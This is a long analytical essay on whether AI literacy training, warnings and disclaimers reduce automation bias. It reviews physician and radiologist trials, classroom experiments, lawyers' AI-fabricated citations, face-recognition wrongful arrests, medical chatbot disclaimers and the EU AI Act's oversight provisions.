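Flags and sources help users only in systems that include them. Training could give users knowledge that they carry from one system to the next, and the EU's AI Act calls for overseers to have it. A course can also spend hours explaining what a disclaimer states in one sentence. If disclaimers fail mainly because they are short, courses should work much better.

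### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to a group that could see the unaltered recommendations, and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the rest.

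According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians had to name three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, pick the most likely one, and propose next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy, all parts | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
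| Accuracy of top choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the drop in accuracy on the three with errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, its top-choice accuracy on those with errors was about 62%, a fall of 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the fall among those who consulted it was about 41 points.

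Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong advice causes automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it, even in physicians with AI training. The trial can't show that the training failed. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

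The trial also can't show how much harm the wrong advice did compared with no advice, because on the three cases where one group saw an error, the other group saw a correct recommendation. Suppose a physician would have missed a diagnosis when working alone or with bad advice, but found it with good advice. The bad advice made this physician no worse off than having no AI, but the missed diagnosis still counts as a loss in the comparison between groups. Separating the harm of bad advice from the missed benefit of good advice would require a third group without any AI.

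### The same course, with and without a language model

The Lahore group ran a separate trial that included a comparison group without access to a language model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training diagnosed up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

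Compared with this, the errors in the 2025 trial look less harmful. By the same reasoning as before, physicians there scored about 62% overall on the flawed cases, well above the 42.6% that physicians in the other trial scored without AI. This comparison is rough because the cases may not have been equally hard. But trained physicians with an AI that is wrong half the time may well still do better than trained physicians without one.

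The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. The physicians must have ignored or missed a fair amount of good advice, so a course that only made them more suspicious could have led to worse care for their patients.

Both groups had taken the course, so it would be wrong to credit it with the 27.5-point gain. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 hardly changed the scores of 50 physicians (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. Training might explain why the physicians in Pakistan benefited so much more, but they also started about 30 points lower and so had more room to improve.

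In a reply to the trial with planted errors, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people regardless of its source. They argued that training should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the advice is, rather than general skepticism. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports the first point, in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

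The reply is a good argument against treating the result as peculiar to AI, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller. It also suggests that a course on how language models work may teach the wrong thing. If physicians follow a mistaken colleague just as readily, their difficulty lies in judging whether a diagnosis fits the patient, and knowing that a model predicts the next word helps little with that.

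### Radiologists with more and less experience

If judging the case is the hard part, years of practice in a specialty should protect people better than a course about AI. The best-known evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category with each image and believed it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

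| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 | −0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 | −0.79 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 | −0.52 |

The last two columns assume that a radiologist who misread an image after a wrong suggestion had followed that suggestion. Some will have chosen a third category instead, so the true values of d′ are probably higher, but the ordering of the groups is still informative. The inexperienced group accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones. The very experienced group showed greater sensitivity, accepting far fewer of the wrong suggestions and, if anything, slightly more of the right ones.

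Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that he had expected bad suggestions to mislead less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the experts. Sánchez cautions that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a clinical system would make, and that the readings had no real consequences. As in the Pakistani trial, the study compares accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after correct advice, so part of each fall in accuracy comes from losing a useful hint.

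A smaller study that Sánchez describes does have an unaided baseline. Ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's error in these cases was a missing prompt, which is probably harder to question than a suggestion on the screen.

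Several studies agree with Dratsch that experience reduces overreliance without removing it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted AI less, which may explain some of their advantage. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much larger effect among 20 residents judging written breast-imaging cases, with an odds ratio of 0.09 in favour of the more senior residents. An effect that extreme in such a small sample is likely to shrink in a larger one. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's diagnosis was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and trainees and fully trained clinicians differed in how they relied on it.

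Experience can also be an advantage outside medicine, though not consistently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the public's. The two groups didn't differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' advantage may have come more from resisting bad advice than from knowing the answers. The advantage was no longer significant when participants saw only the AI's reasoning.

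Researchers can't randomly assign people to 20 years of radiology, and those who stay that long may differ from those who leave. The simplest explanation for the pattern is that experienced readers, unlike novices, already have an opinion about the image, so they notice when a suggestion conflicts with it. Deciding before seeing an AI's advice helps people notice its errors in the same way. This would also explain why experience helps with wrong advice in particular, which general warnings rarely do.

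### Courses about AI in general

AI literacy courses teach people how the technology works, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly. Unlike the trials in Pakistan, several experiments with ordinary users have included a group that was not given a lesson.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian high school students one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other was a short general introduction. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were right and four were wrong.

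| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right recommendations | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The literacy text raised underreliance from 19% to 37%, a statistically significant increase, while the fall in overreliance could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT had been right on 80% of the puzzles, students who read the text would have made about 39 reliance errors per 100 recommendations, compared with 26 for students who did not.

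The two groups had only 17 and 19 students, so these numbers are imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in overreliance runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13, so the lesson might have helped considerably. Students who read it said they better understood how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The lesson is the closest match in the AI research to the standard expert in Wise and Kehn's mock trial, who improved jurors' knowledge without affecting their verdicts. The students did reject more good advice, and in that respect they resemble the jurors who heard the court-appointed expert.

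In the largest test of general AI education, *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed 897 Canadian adults a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, a similar video about making art, or no video. The disinformation video showed how someone could fabricate a news story saying that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. All participants then saw eight news items, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had really happened.

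People who saw the disinformation video were more likely to call items fake (odds ratio 1.16, or roughly four extra items in every hundred). The increase was similar for genuine and fabricated news. Viewers' average d′ was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for those who saw no video, so both groups were close to guessing. The criterion was 0.22 with the video and 0.07 without, but this difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers tested it directly. Most viewers said the video had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

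This is a small skepticism effect. It bears only indirectly on overreliance, because participants were judging news that someone might have faked, not advice from an AI meant to help them. The video also gave no tips on spotting fabrications, and a course that did might work better. Still, Tulin and colleagues measured sensitivity and the criterion separately in a fairly large sample, which few studies of AI education have done, and they found that the warning increased only people's readiness to say no.

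A more engaging lesson can raise knowledge scores without making people's trust more discriminating. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They scored 55.2 on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, compared with 51.4 in the control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The researchers suspect this is because both groups' materials discussed AI's limitations. If so, a brief mention of limitations was enough to lower trust, and the extra understanding had little further effect on it.

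Puppart and Aru cite two other experiments with better results. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short text reduced overreliance by telling people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. This second text was more specific than most AI literacy lessons because it described a situation in which the system was likely to fail.

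### Descriptions of where a system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Participants worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its weak spots. Each person labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 in one problem group and 1 of 5 in another. For bird photographs, the problem groups were pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of woodpecker. People given descriptions saw a note with each problem item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

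Having both the AI and the notes significantly improved overall accuracy on reviews and birds compared with working alone, but not on any task compared with having the AI without notes. The notes helped most clearly on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the notes brought accuracy back up. On satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time without help.

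On the hotel reviews, the notes didn't improve accuracy on the problem items at all, even though participants could have done better by reversing the AI's answers. Each review was either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every review with a note and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Following the AI on every review would have given 73%, and participants averaged less than that in every condition. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

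The participants had nearly everything they needed on the screen when they needed it, but they lacked a rule for using it. Penrod and Cutler thought jurors lacked the same thing. An instruction to "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better, much as the I-I-Eye method teaches jurors what to conclude from a bad lineup. With birds, people could look at the photograph again and see the difference for themselves.

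The notes on problem items may also have helped by making participants rely more on the AI for ordinary items. This appeared to happen in all three tasks, although the differences between the two AI groups on ordinary items weren't significant. If the effect is real, the notes made participants less skeptical of the AI on those items, perhaps because describing where the AI fails implies that it is reliable elsewhere.

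The experiment is a favourable test in one respect, because the researchers had designed the AI's failures and could describe them exactly. They also misleadingly gave its accuracy as 90%, when it was 73% on the items people saw. Each note appeared beside the item it applied to, so participants didn't have to remember anything. After training, people have to recognise a risky case later and recall what they learned about it.

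### Practice with a system's errors

Researchers who studied how pilots and plant operators use automated aids tried letting trainees experience the aids' failures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. Trainees who had experienced occasional failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards than trainees who had only been told that it could fail. The practice reduced the risk of following a false diagnosis but didn't remove it.

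This is a direct comparison between a warning and an experience, and the experience changed what people did. But people may learn only a narrow lesson from it. In a follow-up, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants operate a similar system. During training, the alarm failed to go off for some of them, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failure later relied on the alarm less and overlooked fewer faults when it stayed silent. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully, and followed wrong ones as often as before.

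So the trainees didn't become suspicious of the aid in general, which is good, but they also didn't carry the lesson over to a different kind of error. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed some carry-over. If the result holds, radiologists who practise on an AI's false alarms may be no better prepared for the cancers it fails to mark. Course designers would have to know which kinds of error matter and include each of them.

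The timing of an aid's failures could also matter. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether that was its first or second failure. Failures affected later behaviour more than the time people had spent with a working aid. This is encouraging for training because it suggests that a few well-chosen errors can influence people more than a long run of correct answers.

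A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, nevertheless concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. Nothing since then contradicts the review if preventing the bias means eliminating it. But the experiments in Berlin suggest that the right kind of practice can reduce some errors, and that may be enough for an employer.

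### Newer courses with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop on language models at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how the models work and fail. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, and so did pupils who hadn't attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the model needed, so they tended to produce poor answers.

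| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| d′ for prompts | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score (of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The gain in d′, which concerns prompts, wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). The evidence is better for answers, which are what matter for overreliance. When pupils judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, the judgments of those who had attended the workshop depended more on whether the prompt was good (p = 0.012). These pupils also asked follow-up questions about twice as often when an answer was poor.

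Untrained pupils scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they accepted it. Trained pupils scored no lower on average when they replaced one, presumably because they could write a decent replacement. A general warning would have encouraged the untrained pupils to reject more prompts without teaching them how to write replacements.

Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it. The result with the Estonian students was almost the reverse, since they felt better informed but accepted nearly as many wrong answers. In the French study, pupils' questionnaire answers changed little and didn't predict how they behaved, so a school that evaluated the workshop with a survey would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

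The pupils weren't assigned at random. Whole classes attended or didn't depending on the timetable, so the trained classes may have been better at science to begin with. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. The final scores differ by only one point in 20, and pupils had to remember the lesson for only two days.

A lecture followed by practice doesn't guarantee that people learn to recognise bad advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard an introduction to AI's capabilities and limitations, ranked possible diagnoses for a case, and ranked them again after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that the AI had changed their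 minds, but apparently not whether their rankings had improved.

Weaker students gained the most, so the AI was useful on balance. But the exercise had no untrained group, and the students worked on only one case. To learn to recognize the AI's bad advice, they would need to work through many cases and find out when it had misled them. Hayden and colleagues recommend discussing the results with teachers afterwards, which would provide some of that feedback.

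### Adding a cue to training

The Lahore group has since tested whether extra help during the task benefits trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

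In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw a general benchmark accuracy figure and a traffic-light cue about each case scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is randomised evidence that the two together can improve scores beyond what the course achieved. The trial doesn't separate their effects, but the benchmark figure is the same for every case, so the traffic light seems the likelier cause, provided the three models were reasonably good at spotting the errors.

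Half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the cue raised scores on those cases by about 15 points each. In a hospital where one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the same cue would raise the average score by less than a point, and only if it didn't discourage physicians from following the 19 correct ones.

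## What happens when warned professionals use AI at work

In most experiments so far, people who accepted a wrong output lost little or nothing. At work, a lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing can lose a client or a licence, and police who trust a wrong face recognition match can jail an innocent person. Both professions have had explicit warnings for years, and public records show some of what followed.

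### Five citations in Alabama

A sanctions order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, describes in unusual detail what a lawyer knew and didn't check. The firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 the firm filed two motions containing five citations that ChatGPT had made up, and Johnson's lawyers noticed.

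Matthew Reeves, a partner, had added the citations. Almost two years earlier, the firm had warned all its lawyers by email that a language model's output can appear "perfectly researched and logical while in fact it is wholly inaccurate". The email also introduced a policy requiring lawyers to get written permission before using the technology for research and to check every result by traditional methods. Reeves told the court that he knew about the limits on AI use and hadn't complied. He had first used ChatGPT for questions about diet, family trips and colleges for his son. For the motions, he asked it for cases supporting two points of law and didn't look up any of them in Westlaw or PACER, where lawyers find court decisions and filings.

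Two colleagues could have caught the mistake. William Cranford, who drafted and signed both motions, proofread Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors but didn't normally check citations that came from his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the group, didn't review the first motion. He skimmed the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes. Neither knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

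The time it takes to check doesn't explain this well. Suppose looking up a case takes 3 minutes and always reveals a fake, while filing a fake creates ten hours of extra work. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of a fake is above 0.5%. In Butler Snow's case, the extra work was far greater, as the firm hired another firm, which had 28 lawyers work on more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings.

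A more likely explanation is that Reeves was already sure of the law. He seems to have been right, since the corrected motions cited real cases for the same points. Someone who believes a conclusion has little reason to doubt a citation that supports it. Butler Snow asked the judge, Anna Manasco, to take into account that real cases supported his points. Manasco refused, calling this pure luck and saying that leniency would make lawyers who feel confident more tempted to use AI without verifying it.

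Cranford and Lunsford, by contrast, didn't know they were looking at AI output, though the firm had warned them about AI. When someone copies a chatbot's text into a document, the disclaimer on the chatbot's page isn't copied with it. The outside review found no other invented citations, so their habit of trusting each other's citations had also worked well until then.

After the incident, Butler Snow said it would require lawyers to confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of every citation before filing. A rule that covers every citation can work even when the person checking doesn't know that a colleague used AI.

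### Who took the blame

Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The firm escaped sanctions because Manasco found that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Its warnings therefore helped to clear it, but they made things worse for Reeves, whose conduct Manasco called "recklessness in the extreme", in part because the courts and his own colleagues had alerted him so often. So an organisation can benefit legally from a warning that changes nobody's behaviour, which may be one reason warnings are so common.

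Other courts also hold the person who signs a document responsible for checking it. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its text. Many people who commented thought existing rules were enough. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

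In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem of AI fabrications in court filings had grown despite news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and judges' pleas. The lawyer in that case had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, then given evasive answers about how they got there. The court fined her $2,500. Elrod also wrote that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risk, if they ever could.

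It is unclear whether the certification rule would have worked better. It names a specific act, which a reminder to be careful may not do, but a lawyer can sign a certificate without reading it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a newer court rule that requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

Training lawyers to check AI output doesn't guarantee that they will. In April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion contained AI hallucinations. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm's lawyers can't use generative AI until they complete two training modules, and the firm tracks whether they do. The modules repeatedly describe invented citations and tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything".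 PYMNTS's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge Over AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026) reports that a second review inside the firm also missed the errors. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found them. Earlier that year, Boies Schiller had apologised for failing to catch hallucinated content that a lawyer at another firm had put into a joint filing.

Like the trials of trained physicians, this incident has no untrained group for comparison, so we cannot tell how many similar mistakes, if any, the modules prevented at the firm.

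### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 on 17 May. The page generally includes a case only if a court, rather than just an opponent, has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material.

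*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the decisions in the total involve people representing themselves. These people may never have seen a court's notice or taken a course, so the total isn't a count of warned professionals. In February 2026, Elrod counted 239 cases in the database that involved US lawyers. The database's coverage varies by country and is best for the United States. A separate UK list kept by a barrister reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

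The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse. The later figures suggest that Charlotin is right that cases are falling, but the fall may be smaller than it looks.

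The counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Adding the first quarter and half of the second to those 944 gives roughly 1,620 cases by mid-May, but the database listed only 1,455 at the time. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin has since found well over 100 cases decided before mid-May, and he will probably find more from this autumn too.

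The errors are also becoming harder to spot. Elrod observed that AI now often produces false quotations from real cases or misstates what they decided. A search for the case's name exposes an invented case, but catching a false quotation requires reading the decision. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from courts missing more errors.

### The errors nobody records

Suppose lawyers make N filings with AI's help, and the AI introduces a false authority into a share e of them. Someone catches a share v of these before filing, and a court notices and writes about a share s of the rest. Then

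$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times e \times (1 - v) \times s$$

A warning is meant to make professionals check AI output more often. Nobody measures how often they check, because a lawyer who finds a fake citation and deletes it leaves no public record.

Suppose AI introduces false authorities into 20,000 filings and warned lawyers catch 98% of them, so 400 reach a court. If unwarned lawyers would have caught only 90%, the warnings kept out 1,600 faulty filings. Suppose instead that AI introduces false authorities into only 4,000 filings and lawyers catch 90% with or without warnings. Again 400 reach a court, but the warnings had no effect. If judges notice the same share of errors in both situations, Charlotin's database would contain the same number of cases.

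The recent fall is ambiguous for the same reason. Better models would lower e and more careful lawyers would raise v. Either could reduce the number of cases, so Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but his count can't confirm it. The count also depends on the number of AI-assisted filings. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing like that across the profession, errors reaching court per AI-assisted filing have fallen faster than the number of cases.

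Lawyers still need to check the output of AI tools built for legal work. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. The study tested older versions, and current rates may be much lower.

The missing figures also weaken one of Manasco's arguments for harsher sanctions. 1819 News's *Federal judge sanctions three Butler Snow attorneys over AI generated hallucination* quotes the judge's view that there would not be so many cases to cite if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents, but there might have been far more cases without the fines. The harsher sanctions didn't deter everyone either. Eight months later, according to the same court's *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), another lawyer admitted a "lack of diligence" after filing completely made-up citations.

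When the database held 719 cases, Social Science Space described them as a tiny share of US litigation but added that undetected cases were part of the danger. The records show only that a professional can know the warning and the firm's policy, have a career at stake, and still skip a check that takes a few minutes.

### Face recognition leads

Police face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs, such as those from driving licences, and returns the most similar faces. The culprit may not be in the database, so police forces usually describe a match as a lead to investigate.

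Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) describes the case of Robert Williams in Detroit. After someone stole watches from a shop, the Michigan State Police ran a search on a still from the security video and sent Detroit detectives a report with Williams's licence photograph. The report had a notice at the top, in bold capitals, that it was "not a positive identification", "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause for arrest".

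The detectives put Williams's photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him, and in January 2020 police arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours, though he had nothing to do with the crime.

The notice was specific and prominent, and the detectives didn't entirely ignore it. They took a further step that looked like verification, in which a person who had watched the same video compared the two faces again. This was a poor test of the match because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. Even a genuine eyewitness can go wrong in this way, because an innocent person whom software has picked for resembling the culprit will stand out in a lineup of ordinary strangers. Of the four steps from doubt to decision, the third failed because the detectives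 checked the match with a method that was likely to repeat the error.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. Face recognition had suggested her photograph, and the victim then picked her out of a photo lineup.

By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition matches. Its investigation, *Arrested by AI*, also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after the software identified them, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of the wrongful arrests, police could have cleared the person beforehand through basic work such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

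These are minimum figures, since police often don't disclose that they used the software. They also leave out every match that an officer investigated and dropped, so they can't show how many wrongful arrests the notices prevented or how often a notice led an officer to drop a correct lead.

Detroit replaced the general caution with a stricter rule in June 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Williams. Police there may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition match or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Before showing a witness the matched person's photograph, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit past cases in which they had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

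The notice warned detectives that a match wasn't enough, but didn't specify what would be. The settlement explicitly rules out relying on the check that failed. This is closer to the I-I-Eye method, which gives jurors a default conclusion when the police have run a bad lineup, than to a disclaimer. Like any strict rule, it has a drawback, since police may have to leave a guilty person free while they look for more evidence.

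### Medical chatbots

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no workplace policy or supervisor, so a disclaimer may be the only warning they get. Two studies of how often chatbots give disclaimers seem to contradict each other.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to just under 1% for 2025 models. For medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

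In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to see a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse.

The studies counted disclaimers differently. Sharma and colleagues counted one only if the answer acknowledged that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor wasn't enough. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale and recorded only the highest level in each answer. An answer that read "I am not a doctor, but go to the emergency department" would count as an urgent referral, and its disclaimer would not be recorded. Together, the studies suggest that explicit disclaimers had become rare in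 answers by 2025, while referrals remained almost universal.

Neither result establishes what users see in late 2026, because all of these models are now old and Reis and colleagues used the companies' programming interfaces, which leave out any permanent notice an app displays under the conversation.

Losing the disclaimers may matter less than it seems, because a standard notice had only a weak effect on people in controlled tests. A referral at least gives the user something to do. In the study by Reis and colleagues, all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms, whereas a fixed disclaimer can't vary with urgency.

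But the models were not very selective. The researchers judged that online advice was enough at first for 77 of the 227 questions. Even if all 27 answers without a referral were to those questions, 91% of the answers to them still mentioned seeing a professional. Much of this may be sensible, since "see a doctor if it gets worse" is reasonable advice for a mild rash. But a sentence that appears in nearly every answer is a weak signal that something is wrong. It also concerns how serious the symptoms might be rather than whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer about a trivial complaint would come with no stronger warning than a right one.

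### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a funeral in 2022 and asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Its answer linked to the page of the airline's website that set out the policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund.

In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer who had received incorrect information from its chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

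This puts the duty to check on a different person than in the lawyers' cases. A lawyer who signs a motion promises a court that it is sound, and has the skill and the databases to make sure. Moffatt had made no such promise, and was asking the company that wrote the policy. The ruling also fits evidence about how people use links. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a source for only about a quarter of the answers that included one, so a company can't assume that customers will catch a wrong answer because the correct page is one click away.

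The case was about correct information on another page, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had displayed a clear disclaimer. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. Blanchard and colleagues take this case and the lawyers' cases as a sign that disclosing that AI can make mistakes gives organisations limited protection.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes beyond notices by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

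Awareness is the weakest item on that list. Reeves knew that ChatGPT invents things, and knowing it didn't help him. A provider that met the requirement by adding a line about automation bias to the manual would do roughly what judges did with the Telfaire instruction. The duties about interpreting and overriding outputs are more promising, because they might require a provider to show the evidence behind an output or make it quick to reject.

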